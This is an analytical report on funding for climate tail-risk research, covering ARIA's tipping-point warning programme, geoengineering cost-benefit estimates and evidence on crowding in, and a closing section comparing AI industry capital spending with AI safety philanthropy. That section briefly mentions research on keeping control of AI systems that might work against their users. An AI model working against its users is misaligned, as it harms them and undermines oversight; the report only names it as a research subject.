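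It is harder to judge whether the programme reaches the 0.1 per cent chance it needs to break even, because that depends on several uncertain events. Suppose the subpolar gyre has a 10 per cent chance of tipping in the next few decades, the warning system has a 25 per cent chance of giving a credible warning in time, and governments have a 20 per cent chance of acting on it effectively. The product is 0.5 per cent, five times the break-even chance. If the last two chances are only 5 per cent each, the product is 0.025 per cent, a quarter of the break-even chance. The £114 billion must also be net of the cost of acting.

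This calculation covers the whole budget, but a funder needs to know whether adding to it is worthwhile. The £33 million that ARIA has added since the launch breaks even if it raises the chance of averting the same loss by 0.03 percentage points. To break even, another £1 million would have to raise that chance by about 1 in 114,000.

Keller, Deutsch and colleagues examined a similar investment in *Early detection of changes in the North Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*. They found that a system able to warn of a collapse in the Atlantic overturning circulation would probably pass a cost-benefit test, according to Innovations Report's *Will North Atlantic threshold response to ocean changes be enough?* Better-placed instruments could considerably improve the projections. But the value they describe comes from information that arrives before the ocean is committed to a collapse.

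### Who would act on a warning

In *From signals to decisions* (2026), ARIA describes growing interest among governments. Iceland treats a possible collapse of the overturning circulation as a national security concern, Finland is funding research on how a collapse would affect it, and the Nordic Council of Ministers has examined the policy implications. Britain includes the wider consequences of ecosystem collapse in its security planning. None of these steps yet commits a government to build or move anything.

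Most of these governments could do little to prevent a collapse, because they produce a small share of the world's emissions. They would use a warning to adapt, for example by changing fishing quotas, heating systems or crops. Preventing the collapse would require the largest emitters to act, and emission cuts lower peak warming only slowly. Du Plessis and colleagues note that even a late response can sometimes work.

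The warning has to come early enough for people to decide and then act. If it comes 15 years before the event, and a government takes 5 years to decide and 12 to rebuild its ports and power supply, the work finishes two years too late.

A warning may also lack details that a planner needs. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (Lohmann, 2025) uses a simple model in which water stops sinking in one region of the ocean and later in another. In the model, it was hard to tell from the warning signs whether a partial or a full collapse would follow, or when. A government would prepare quite differently for a partial collapse than for a full one.

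The Ditlevsens' prominent 2023 paper, *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, estimated that the collapse would happen around mid-century. They said that their 150 years of indirect records only marginally met the conditions for an early warning, and when other scientists varied the data, the estimated date could shift by thousands of years. A port authority cannot plan around a range that wide, so narrowing it could be worth more than issuing another warning.

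### What geoengineering research might be worth

Estimates for solar geoengineering are far larger. In *The value of information about solar geoengineering*, Harding, Belaia and Keith (2022) calculate that reducing uncertainty about its effectiveness by a third by 2030 would be worth about 4.5 trillion dollars. They put the cost of a large research programme at about 2 billion dollars, so the benefit would be more than 2,000 times the cost.

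Harding and colleagues used a version of DICE, Nordhaus's model of the climate and economy, in which a single planner chooses the world's emission cuts, carbon removal and geoengineering. The planner does not know how well geoengineering would reverse the effects of greenhouse gases in different regions. The model represents the regional effects of greenhouse gases as one arrow and those of geoengineering as another. If the arrows point in exactly opposite directions, the right amount of geoengineering cancels all the damage. If they are out of line by an angle θ, at least sin²θ of the damage remains however much geoengineering is used, because damage in the model grows with the square of the change in climate. That share is 7 per cent at the median angle of 15° and about half at 47°, the worst of the model's five cases.

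The planner's choices depend heavily on this angle. If the planner learns it in 2050, the amount of cooling in 2100 ranges from 2 to 6 watts per square metre, and the date of net-zero emissions varies by two centuries. The value of knowing the angle is how much better the average outcome is when the planner can choose a policy for each of the five cases than when one policy has to serve them all. Perfect knowledge would have been worth 9.3 trillion dollars if it had arrived in 2020, and would be worth about 5 trillion if it arrived in 2120. Most of the gain comes from lower climate damage rather than savings on emission cuts.

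The same method puts the value of perfect knowledge of climate sensitivity at 18 trillion dollars if geoengineering is unavailable and 6 trillion if it is available. A working emergency response reduces the losses from being wrong about the climate, so success in one branch of tail research can lower the value of another.

The estimate depends most on what the planner might learn. In all five cases geoengineering can remove at least 45 per cent of the world's climate damage, and even in the least favourable one the planner uses a good deal of it. The model therefore has no case in which the planner learns that geoengineering is a mistake. It also fixes the combined cost of deployment and side effects, such as ozone loss, at 0.1 per cent of world output for each watt of cooling. Harding and colleagues say they deliberately assumed more uncertainty than the evidence justifies and leaned towards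 underestimating how well the technology works. But greater uncertainty generally makes information more valuable, so these assumptions do not necessarily make the estimate conservative.

They also do not show that 2 billion dollars would remove a third of the uncertainty. Meier and Traeger (2023), in *Uncertain Remedies to Fight Uncertain Consequences*, think research is unlikely to reduce the uncertainty about side effects much before large-scale tests. If they are right, another million dollars spent on models or laboratory work would buy much less than the average return suggests. They add that estimates of geoengineering's benefits depend heavily on the assumed side effects, which Harding and colleagues hold constant. Even deployment might leave some uncertainty, because in one study they cite, spraying sulphur slowed learning about climate sensitivity.

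Even if research had only a 1 per cent chance of producing the 4.5 trillion dollars, it would be worth 45 billion, more than 20 times its cost. The possible harms should also be weighted by their probability. Harding and colleagues find that a planner who is wrongly certain that geoengineering works perfectly, and learns the truth in 2050, costs the world 1.9 trillion dollars on average. If the research programme raised the chance of such overconfidence by slightly more than 2 percentage points, the expected harm would cancel the 45 billion.

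Uncorrected mistakes cost far more. Harding and colleagues estimate that believing geoengineering is perfect when the angle is 45° costs about 115 trillion dollars, the opposite mistake costs about 95 trillion, and a moratorium on deployment until 2050 would cost about 10 trillion. They conclude that ruling out geoengineering can be as costly as relying on it too much. That comparison assumes that the alternative to a moratorium is a wise planner acting for the whole world, which critics of geoengineering consider impossible. Harding and colleagues acknowledge that, with many governments, better information could make conditions worse by encouraging one of them to act alone.

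### Whether the field could use more money

Even if research as a whole has a high return, more money helps only if the field still has good projects and people to fund. For work on tipping points, the best evidence on this comes from ARIA, which has had to assemble a programme quickly. Its first call offered £46 million of the original £81 million, for projects costing from £50,000, for a field test, to £15 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. ARIA now lists 25 funded teams.

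Many of the people on the programme are new to the subject. One project leader at Durham University previously measured atmospheric turbulence for astronomers, and a team in Sheffield is using cosmic rays to monitor the ice sheet. The two programme directors are biomedical physicists. This suggests that money can attract skilled people from other fields, so the number of existing tipping point specialists does not strictly limit how much research can be done.

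The research also shows signs of being concentrated. Britain's National Oceanography Centre says in *NOC awarded £11m for climate tipping point early warning systems research* that it is involved in eight of ARIA's projects, worth more than £11 million in total, and leads three of them. If several projects need the same oceanographers or ships, more money could raise costs or cause delays before it produced more research.

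Sixteen of the 25 teams build or deploy sensors, and the other nine work on models and warning methods. The second funding call is meant to fill gaps in continuous ocean monitoring, forecasts for the next few years and decades, and the study of impacts and responses. ARIA has not yet chosen the winners, so part of the £114 million is still unallocated, as is some of the money in its geoengineering programme.

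Unallocated money makes another general donation to ARIA's programmes less urgent, but the wider field may still need funding. A new programme takes time to choose projects, and its priorities exclude some useful work. ARIA's founding document, for example, kept the focus on Greenland and the subpolar gyre, although scientists had suggested adding Antarctica. The share of good proposals that win funding would be a better measure of need than the size of the budget. If ARIA turned away many strong teams for lack of money, a donor could fund them immediately. If it struggled to find enough strong teams, training researchers or paying for a few years of preparatory work might achieve more than another round of grants.

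The need seems greatest for research that informs decisions. Bale and Bohndiek reserved some of the programme's modelling money for studies that weigh the cost of a warning system against the harm from crossing a tipping point. Such studies need few instruments and could show whether the more expensive parts of the system are worth building, so another million dollars might achieve more if spent on them than on a sensor network.

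### Findings that nobody uses

A sceptic might say that governments already have enough information to act and are not using it. Their pledges fall far short of the emission cuts that scientists say are needed, and *Do early warning signals of tipping points lead to better decisions?* reports that the statistical methods for detecting these signals have yet to be applied directly in management.

Better information could encourage people to take more risk. In the model in *Balancing the Risk of Tipping*, managers with a warning system are more cautious at first, but take more risks later if no warning comes. A government might take a decade without warnings as proof of safety and delay emission cuts, when the system had actually missed the signs. The managers in the model still benefit from the system because they can adjust their caution to what they learn, but only if they know how often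 it fails.

One reply is that vague information may partly explain inaction. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, cites theory and experiments showing that uncertainty about where a dangerous threshold lies makes cooperation harder. If countries know that the threshold is at 2 °C, each can see that its extra emissions might push everyone over it, but if the threshold could be anywhere between 1.5 and 4 °C, each has more reason to hope that its emissions will make no difference. Research would have to narrow the range a good deal to change this.

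A city can raise its sea wall and a fishing fleet can change its plans without global cooperation. Research can help them even when it leaves them less certain, a possibility that Resources' *Investing in Information to Respond to a Changing Climate* discusses. A city that learns its forecast of sea-level rise was too confident might choose a wall with foundations strong enough to take extra height later.

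ARIA also argues that better ocean measurements and forecasts would be useful even if a reliable warning of tipping proves impossible. That is a reasonable case for the sensors, though these benefits would probably be much smaller than those of averting a collapse. The programme now starts by identifying which decisions depend on better information and when it will be too late to make them. It plans to test an early version of the system on a real user's decision in late 2027.

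## Whether mainstream funding draws money towards tail research or away from it

Mainstream climate spending may help or hinder tail research, and what a donor should do depends on which. If it draws scientists and donors away from the worst cases (crowding out), tail research needs dedicated funding that nobody can divert. If it instead supplies tail research with models, data and trained people (crowding in), moving mainstream money into tail research could damage both.

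Tail research's share of climate philanthropy can fall even when growth in the total draws money towards it, so a falling share is not evidence of crowding out. Suppose climate philanthropy grows from $10 billion to $15 billion a year, and the growth leads donors to raise their spending on tail research from $30 million to $40 million. The share falls from 0.30 to 0.27 per cent, although tail research gains $10 million a year. A test for crowding out would compare what tail research received with what it would have received without the growth, which nobody can observe directly.

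### How mainstream work could crowd out the worst cases

The simplest way mainstream funding can draw money away from tail research is through a fixed budget. If a research council has 100 million dollars for climate science and its government asks it to spend 10 million of that on heat pumps, the council has to fund less of something else. Supercomputer time is limited too, so a modelling centre that uses its hours to compare 1.5 with 2 °C of warming has fewer left for studying 4 °C.

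Scientists also shift their research towards large calls for proposals because they have staff to pay. The effect can outlast the grant, since doctoral students learn the methods it funded and build careers on them. Policy targets can redirect research without any new money. Once governments have promised to stay below 2 °C, they ask how to do it, and researchers who want to be useful answer that question.

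Beliefs can also draw researchers and money away from tail research. A young scientist who expects senior colleagues to find work on societal collapse alarmist may choose a safer subject. A donor who reads that the world invests $2 trillion a year in climate may decide that the problem is being dealt with and give to another cause, even though almost none of that money pays for work such as ice-sheet modelling.

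### How it could crowd them in

Much tail research relies on tools that mainstream climate budgets paid for, for other purposes. Scientists who simulate reflective particles in the stratosphere, for example, run ordinary climate models with standard emission scenarios. Such a study might cost $200,000 and use a model that cost $50 million to build. Without mainstream funding for the model, the study would cost $50.2 million and would probably never happen. Mainstream spending on satellites, ocean sensors and university training lowers the cost of tail research in the same way.

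When mainstream climate work already has many funders, new donors can also be drawn to neglected areas such as tail research. Martin, Elliott and van Osdol (2026) write in *The State of the ARC, Fall 2026* that they started Advanced Research for Climate Emergencies (ARC), a programme at Renaissance Philanthropy, to concentrate on work that is "structurally neglected and underfunded". If fewer people had been funding solar power, it might have seemed neglected instead.

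Public concern can raise both budgets, and so can the visible failure of the main plan. Elliott, who directs ARC, told Heatmap News that the world had passed every reasonable threshold at which the existing approach could still lead to a safe climate. He called Donald Trump's second election a "nail in the coffin". According to Marcus, in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun*, the three founders of the geoengineering company Stardust were nuclear and particle physicists with a similar motive. They had become alarmed that warming was already passing the limits in the Paris Agreement. In these cases the failure of mainstream efforts attracted people to tail research, so fewer might have joined if those efforts had been more successful.

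Several of these mechanisms can operate at once. Climate research provides little direct evidence on which is strongest, but economists have studied similar questions in medicine, energy and charity.

### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of biomedical research, lets scientists propose most of their own projects. It also runs targeted competitions, each setting aside 2 to 3 million dollars for a narrow topic such as brain tumours in children. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) describes a comparison of scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated NIH budget limits. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years.

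Myers also estimated how much money it takes to attract a scientist to a new topic. He used data on how much each competition offered, how similar each scientist's earlier work was to its topic, and who applied. If scientists ignored 3 million dollars for an unfamiliar topic but competed for 2 million for a familiar one, for example, he could infer that the extra million was not enough to make them switch. He calculated that scientists would change their work by 30 per cent, a common amount in his data, only if they expected about 4 million dollars, which is more than any of the NIH's usual grants provides.

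Familiarity with a topic influenced scientists far more than money did. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being among the 1 per cent of scientists whose past work was closest to the topic had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

If climate scientists are as reluctant to move, a large call for research on heat pumps will draw few ice-sheet specialists away, but tail research programmes will also struggle to recruit. At 4 million dollars per scientist, ARIA's enlarged tipping point budget of £114 million, or about 155 million dollars, would be enough to get only about 39 scientists to change their work by 30 per cent. This comparison is crude, because the money also pays for the research itself, and an engineer who adapts a sensor for use in the ocean may not have to change direction as much as a biologist who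 takes up a new disease. The fading effect is a clearer concern for ARIA, because a five-year programme may not leave a lasting field behind unless other funders continue it.

Familiarity also affects which worst-case research benefits from mainstream climate funding. Atmospheric chemists already know much of the science relevant to reflective particles, as oceanographers do for the subpolar gyre. Research on societal collapse draws on other specialists, such as historians of famine, and climate budgets train few historians. Mainstream funding should therefore help research on the physical climate more than research on collapse, which fits the gap that Kemp and colleagues describe.

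*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), the published version of the study, found that more productive scientists pursue targeted grants, which may more than make up for targeted programmes' high cost.

### Public grants and private patents

Drug companies might do less research when the government pays for it, or more because public science gives them new ideas. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues tested this in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (2019), using the way the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awards grants. Each NIH institute funds applications in order of their scores until its money runs out. Applications just above and below the cutoff are of similar quality, so winning is largely luck. If a research area has ten applications close to the cutoff, about five should win. If seven win, the area gets extra money for reasons that have little to do with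 its promise.

An extra $10 million of NIH money led to about 2.7 more private-sector patents in related work, or one patent for every two to three grants. Since the number of patents rose, companies did not cut their own research enough to cancel the effect of the public money.

The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 1.4 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly zero to 5.4 patents. A second method, which adjusts for trends in each disease and each branch of science but does not rely on luck at the cutoff, gave 3.6 patents with a narrower interval. However, it cannot fully rule out that the NIH backed areas that were about to succeed anyway. Patents also measure results rather than spending. As Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge, companies could have spent less and still patented more, for example by hiring people whom the NIH had trained.

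Half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for. This is encouraging for tail research because it shows that knowledge can benefit a neighbouring field that nobody intended to help. A grant for ordinary cloud physics, for example, might help researchers study whether low clouds would break up in a very hot world. But almost nobody can sell a better estimate of the chance of famine the way a company can sell a new drug, so mainstream science can make tail research cheaper without making anyone willing to pay for it.

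### What energy research displaced

*Where does energy R&D come from?* (Popp and Newell, 2012) found no evidence that growth in energy research takes money from industries that do none. The study followed 16 American industries from 1983 to 1997, and seven of them from 1973 to cover the energy crises (an earlier version, Popp and Newell, 2009, gives more detail on the method). When companies across the economy spent more on energy research, industries that did little of it kept their own research budgets about the same.

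Popp and Newell describe their results for industries that devoted at least 5 per cent of their research to energy as less certain. Total research in these industries did not rise dollar for dollar with energy research. Companies may have cut other projects, but the smaller rise is not strong evidence that they did, because the figure for energy research covered the whole economy and no single industry did all of it.

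In a summary also called *Where does energy R&D come from?*, Popp reports from company data that in the alternative energy industry, each extra patent on alternative energy came with about one fewer patent on something else. Carmakers' clean energy patents had no such effect. At 12 oil refining companies, patents in drilling and refining tended to fall as those in alternative energy rose. The working paper's results had suggested that a shortage of finance limited these companies' research, but the published version attributes the displacement to the pursuit of profit, because research on alternatives had become a better investment than research on oil.

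A funder may want this kind of displacement, for example if a study of export bans replaced one more simulation of maize yields.

Displacement appeared within companies, where managers divide a limited number of researchers between projects, but not between unrelated industries. A family that buys an electric car is therefore unlikely to take anything away from ice-sheet research, and most of the 2 trillion dollars of climate finance is spending of this kind. Crowding out is a more serious possibility within research budgets and climate philanthropy, for example when a university hires a specialist in heat pumps instead of one in ice sheets.

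Popp also warns about sudden increases in funding, citing a study by the economist Austan Goolsbee that found government research spending partly raises the pay of existing scientists, because training new ones takes years. A rapid rise in funding for tipping-point research could likewise raise oceanographers' pay, which would make every other project that needs them more expensive.

### Government grants and private donations

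Geoengineering research depends heavily on donors, who may give less when a government pays. *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011) examined the tax returns of 8,062 American charities from 1985 to 2002, mainly in social services, housing and food. On average, a government grant of 1,000 dollars left a charity only 410 dollars better off.

| Effect of the grant | Change, dollars |
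|---|---|
| The grant itself | +1,000 |
| Donors' direct response to it | +45 |
| Donations lost because the charity did less fundraising | −772 |
| Fundraising costs saved | +137 |
| Net gain | +410 |

Private donations fell because the charities asked for less, not because donors withdrew when the government stepped in. A glacier research group that wins a public grant could therefore keep most of its private donations by continuing to ask for them, and a government could make continued fundraising a condition of the grant. The exact figures may not apply to climate, though. Andreoni and Payne left environmental charities out of their main sample because including them made the results extreme.

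Other studies differ on the total effect. *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni 2019) summarises research on more than 13,000 Canadian charities, where grants displaced a nearly equal amount of private giving. As in the United States, most of the loss came from charities fundraising less, and people who gave directly gave more.

In Britain, grants seemed to attract other money. Andreoni and his colleagues compared charities with similar scores in a competition for lottery money, including cases where the lower-scoring charity won. Winning a grant raised a charity's total income, and the benefit lasted well beyond the year of the award. The signs that grants attracted other money were strongest for charities with incomes below 1 million pounds a year. A grant can reassure donors that somebody has checked a charity's work, and it can cover the start-up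 costs of a project that no single donor would pay for. Many tail research groups are small and new, so the British result may be the best guide to how private donors will respond to ARIA's grants.

Reviews of the wider literature also disagree. *Government support and charitable donations*, a meta-analysis by de Wit and Bekkers (2016), found a negative correlation between government support and donations in about two thirds of earlier estimates. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* found little evidence of crowding out. Both could be right if many of the negative correlations are small, because the two-thirds figure doesn't measure their size.

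Most of this research is about what happens to donations when the government supports the same charity or cause. Mainstream climate spending might instead push donors towards a different cause. De Wit (2017), in *Government Expenditures and Philanthropic Donations*, found across 19 countries that where governments spent more on health and social protection, donors turned towards the environment, international aid and the arts. He calls this "crosswise crowding-in", but does not consider his evidence conclusive because 19 countries is a small sample. Donors who think governments are taking care of solar power might likewise turn to tipping points, or they might stop giving to climate causes altogether.

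### The 1.5 °C report as evidence of crowding out

When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they invited the IPCC to write a special report on 1.5 °C of warming. Scientists produced many new studies for the report, which appeared in 2018. This is good evidence that governments' targets influence what researchers study.

It is weaker evidence that the report displaced tail research, because displacement depends on what the contributors would otherwise have done. An economist who calculated how to reach 1.5 °C might have calculated how to reach 2 °C instead. Some of the work also covered the worst cases, because scientists comparing 1.5 with 2 °C had to consider whether the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets might cross a threshold between the two.

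The report also cannot explain most of the shift in attention that Jehn and colleagues measured. Excluding it lowers the share of temperature mentions in the sixth assessment that refer to 1.5 °C only from 49 to 45 per cent. The shift began before anyone had asked for the report, which again suggests that the targets themselves caused it. If so, the special report on catastrophe that Kemp and colleagues want might redirect research at little cost compared with a new programme.

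### Quadrature and the new donors

The Quadrature Climate Foundation, a British foundation that mostly supports ordinary climate work, is the clearest example of crowding in. It has spent or committed 50 million dollars on solar geoengineering, as much as the Simons Foundation, which mainly funds mathematics and basic science. SRM360's figures imply that Quadrature spent about 15 million dollars of this by the end of 2025. The other 35 million is about a third of what philanthropists have promised the field from 2026 onwards.

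A foundation with climate experts on staff can judge a geoengineering proposal more easily than one that has to hire them, and it may notice sooner when emission cuts fall behind. But nobody has published a list of the mainstream climate foundations that considered geoengineering and decided against it. If there were twenty, Quadrature would look like an exception.

Quadrature's grants may also have displaced its other climate work. If its budget did not grow, 50 million dollars for geoengineering means 50 million less for that work. The grants would then crowd in money for scientists who study reflective particles and crowd out money for groups that campaign against coal.

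Experts and activists are also moving between the two fields. The *Funder Learning Series* page lists 20 briefings that Outlier Projects held for funders between June 2025 and May 2026. The first speaker was Phil Duffy, a climate scientist who had worked in the Biden White House. At another session, two youth-led climate organisations from the Arctic and sub-Saharan Africa explained why they had shifted towards research on climate intervention. At least four sessions were about methane, contrails or carbon removal, so the series may also lead donors to overlooked parts of mitigation. The list does not show whether any attendees funded either kind of work.

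### Why elevenfold growth does not show a cause

Solar geoengineering received 19.1 million dollars from 2011 to 2015 and 214 million from 2021 to 2025, about eleven times as much. SRM360 puts the increase at more than eightfold after inflation. Climate finance also grew, doubling between 2019 and 2024. This could be read as crowding in, with growth in the larger budget increasing the smaller one.

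However, geoengineering funding could have grown from 19.1 to 214 million dollars even if mainstream spending drew money away from it. If geoengineering would have received 300 million from 2021 to 2025 without the growth in mainstream spending, that growth reduced its funding by 86 million. If it would have received only 100 million, the growth in mainstream spending increased its funding by 114 million.

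Rising temperatures could also have caused both increases. In response to a hot summer, a government might subsidise heat pumps and a billionaire might fund research on reflective particles, without either decision affecting the other.

Funding started at less than 4 million dollars a year, so a few decisions could multiply it. Stardust alone raised 75 million of the 214 million dollars. Without that money, the increase is about sevenfold, or between five and six times after inflation. Stardust's backers are venture capitalists, and the first of them, Awz Ventures, has ties to defence agencies. ARIA is a public agency that supports speculative research in many fields. Neither source of money clearly depended on the size of the mainstream climate budget.

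Growth in one part of tail research may also reduce another. According to SRM360, Stardust collaborates with university researchers in the United States, Britain and Israel, and said it had relationships with more than two dozen other organisations. The company may be paying for research that universities could not otherwise afford. But it may also be taking up the time of some of the few people who could have done independent research, and perhaps restricting what they can publish.

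### American science cuts as a test

A sudden fall in mainstream science funding could show how much tail research depends on it. If tail research relies on models and observations it shares with mainstream science, cutting them should harm work on tipping points and geoengineering even when nobody cuts that work directly. If the two mainly compete, the cuts should free scientists to do tail research and donors to fund it.

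The Trump administration has proposed cuts of this kind. Its budget for fiscal year 2026 would have closed the research arm of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and cut the National Science Foundation's funding by more than half. In December 2025 it announced a plan to break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, whose climate model many geoengineering studies use. Cuts could also affect measurements such as those from the RAPID array, a line of instruments funded jointly by Britain and the United States that has measured the Atlantic overturning circulation since 2004.

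So far the test has been weaker than these proposals suggest, because Congress mostly refused the cuts to science funding. Sweaty Spice's *The Defense Held and the Building Emptied Anyway*, a blog post, argues that American science is still losing people. It cites a poll by the journal *Nature* in which three quarters of the US-based scientists who responded were considering leaving the country. People worried about their jobs may be more likely to answer such a poll, and many who consider leaving will stay. Those who do leave may continue the same work elsewhere. An oceanographer who moves from Massachusetts to Southampton, for example, might join one of ARIA's teams.

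The harm could also take years to appear. Papers published on the Atlantic this year use measurements from earlier years, and a satellite can keep working long after a government cancels its replacement. A two-year gap in ocean measurements might not change the number of papers published in 2027 but still make a warning in the 2030s less reliable.

US government funding for geoengineering appears to be falling, because commitments from 2026 onwards are very small, although later grants could raise them. Cuts to general science may not be the cause. Florida and Tennessee have banned geoengineering, and federal officials may avoid the subject for political reasons.

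Even a clear change in tail research funding would be hard to interpret, because the same political events can both raise and lower it. Trump's return to office threatened the observations that tail researchers use, but also convinced Elliott that ordinary climate policy had failed. If private funding for tail research rises while government science shrinks, donors may be filling a gap, reacting to the election or following earlier plans. New donations can't easily replace a national network of satellites and ships. No published study seems to have separated these effects, so the American cuts do not yet show whether crowding in or crowding out is stronger.

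### Data that would settle the matter

A better test would use changes in mainstream funding that are unrelated to interest in the worst cases. Azoulay and colleagues' method could work for climate wherever a research council funds proposals in order of their scores. Economists could follow scientists who narrowly won or lost a mainstream climate grant and compare what share of each group later published on tipping points, extreme warming or collapse. Mainstream grants would be crowding tail research in if the share were higher among the winners, and crowding it out if it were lower.

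This would need many scientists, because tail research is rare. If 2 per cent of the losers and 3 per cent of the winners published on it within five years, the economists would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Several countries would probably have to combine records from many years.

ARIA could do a smaller study now, because it knows which teams it funded and which it turned down. If the rejected teams found other money and did the same work, ARIA's grants probably replaced other funding. If they returned to their previous subjects, the grants probably added to total funding. The teams' earlier publications would also show whether ARIA drew people from mainstream climate science, other tail research or unrelated fields.

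The most useful evidence about donors would be complete grant records that begin several years before a foundation's first tail research grant. Quadrature's records could show whether its other climate grants fell when its geoengineering grants began. Foundations' endowments also rise and fall with financial markets, so economists could compare foundations that had good years with those that had bad years and see where the extra money went.

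Researchers could learn from the American cuts by comparing projects that depend heavily on American models and instruments with similar projects that do not. Besides dollars and papers, they should count interrupted measurements and cancelled simulations, which would show damage earlier. They could begin with geoengineering, because SRM360 already tracks its funding. For research on extreme warming and collapse, someone would first have to identify the projects and their costs.

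## What is spent on AI and on preventing AI catastrophe

In AI, the closest equivalent of climate finance is the money companies invest in computing. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent) expect capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026. That is more than a third of annual climate finance. Philanthropists expect to put about $1.85 billion into AI safety this year. This covers research meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, including loss of human control, and related work such as training researchers and advising governments.

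### What the industry invests in

Capital spending is money spent on buildings and equipment that last for years. The forecasts in the table come from Fitzgerald, and the amounts already spent come from a Turkish report on the companies' accounts, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*.

| Company | Forecast for 2026 in January, $ billion | Forecast in October, $ billion | Spent January–September, $ billion |
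|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 175.7 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 132.0 |
| Microsoft | Over 140 (estimate) | 170 | 106.0 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | 83.1 |
| Total | Over 640 | 720–740 | 496.7 |

Fitzgerald's own total for the nine months is higher, at over $515 billion, perhaps because it includes equipment that the companies lease. By either total, the companies have already spent about two thirds of their budget for the year.

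Most of the money goes to chips and data centres, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarises *Financial Times* reporting. The companies also pay for power supplies, cooling systems and fast network connections.

The total is only a rough measure of investment in AI. It includes some equipment that does other work, such as running Meta's social networks, but the four forecasts leave out companies such as SpaceX, which plans to invest $88.1 billion this year and is expanding its Colossus data centres in Tennessee. They also leave out running costs such as salaries and electricity, which make up much of the cost of AI research.

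Like the buyers of solar farms, these companies expect to earn their money back. Amazon's cloud business, which rents out computing, grew by 39 per cent in a year to $46 billion in the third quarter. Investors are less sure, and the four companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after publishing their latest results. Their operations produced $498 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, barely more than they invested.

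### What philanthropists give to AI safety

The most recent survey is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November by Manifund, an online platform for charitable grants. The amounts it lists for 13 funders total $566 million in 2025 and $1,852 million in 2026. Manifund describes many of the figures as best guesses and warns that some money appears twice. For example, Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes grants.

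| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected in 2026, $ million | What the 2026 figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Commitments, some of them for several years |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview | 60 | 200 | A target on a web page that Longview has since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | The most it plans to give across its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | 100 | A target, with over 60 raised by August |
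| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Grants expected from its main round |
| Seven others | 32 | 138 | A mixture of grants, plans and estimates |

Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for 72 per cent of the 2025 total and 54 per cent of the 2026 total. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Moskovitz is also funding $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants this year. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time, and that the growing prominence of AI had not yet brought in many large new donors.

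### Money pledged and money spent

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August. Manifund's figure of $409 million for 2025 is higher because it combines two of Coefficient's public grant lists, one of which also covers other global catastrophic risks.

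Some of these commitments cover more than one year, so their total is not annual spending. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might work against their users, will receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, will receive $68 million over three years. The largest grant, $160 million, will support Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

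If Coefficient's average grant lasts two years and is paid in equal annual instalments, Coefficient would spend about $675 million in 2026, which is half of what it committed in 2025 plus half of what it commits in 2026. This would reduce the total for all 13 funders from $1.85 billion to about $1.5 billion. The organisations receiving the money may take even longer to spend it, since Coefficient says the field has more promising projects than people to work on them.

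The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but by November it had not published a list of them. The programme covers the safety of AI models, but also biological and cyber threats and AI's effects on young people, so only part of the money would go to preventing a catastrophe caused by AI itself.

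Across all its programmes, the Foundation had announced commitments of $815 million and approved agreements worth over $750 million by late September, but had paid out just under $200 million, according to a news report that Manifund cites. Some of its other giving concerns AI but is not safety work. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes $50 million for 163 non-profits in community services, the arts and local journalism.

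Companies also promise equipment instead of cash. In October the chip maker Nvidia pledged computing time that it valued at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Manifund's table leaves out this pledge, which would add $50 million a year at Nvidia's valuation. Providing the computing time may cost Nvidia less than that.

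### Public money

Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most powerful AI models before their release. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26, then £240 million over the four years to 2029/30, or £60 million (about $82 million) a year (DSIT, 2025). The department describes this as enough to maintain the Institute's current operations.

The government has since promised the Institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the Institute spends this over the same four years, its budget will be £90 million a year instead of £60 million. The United States, Canada and other countries have institutes too, so Britain's budget is only part of what governments spend.

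The AI Security Institute also runs the Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers. The Institute says the project started in July 2025 with over £15 million, and that new partners raised its funding to £27 million. The Alignment Project says it awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, with a limit of £1 million for each researcher or team.

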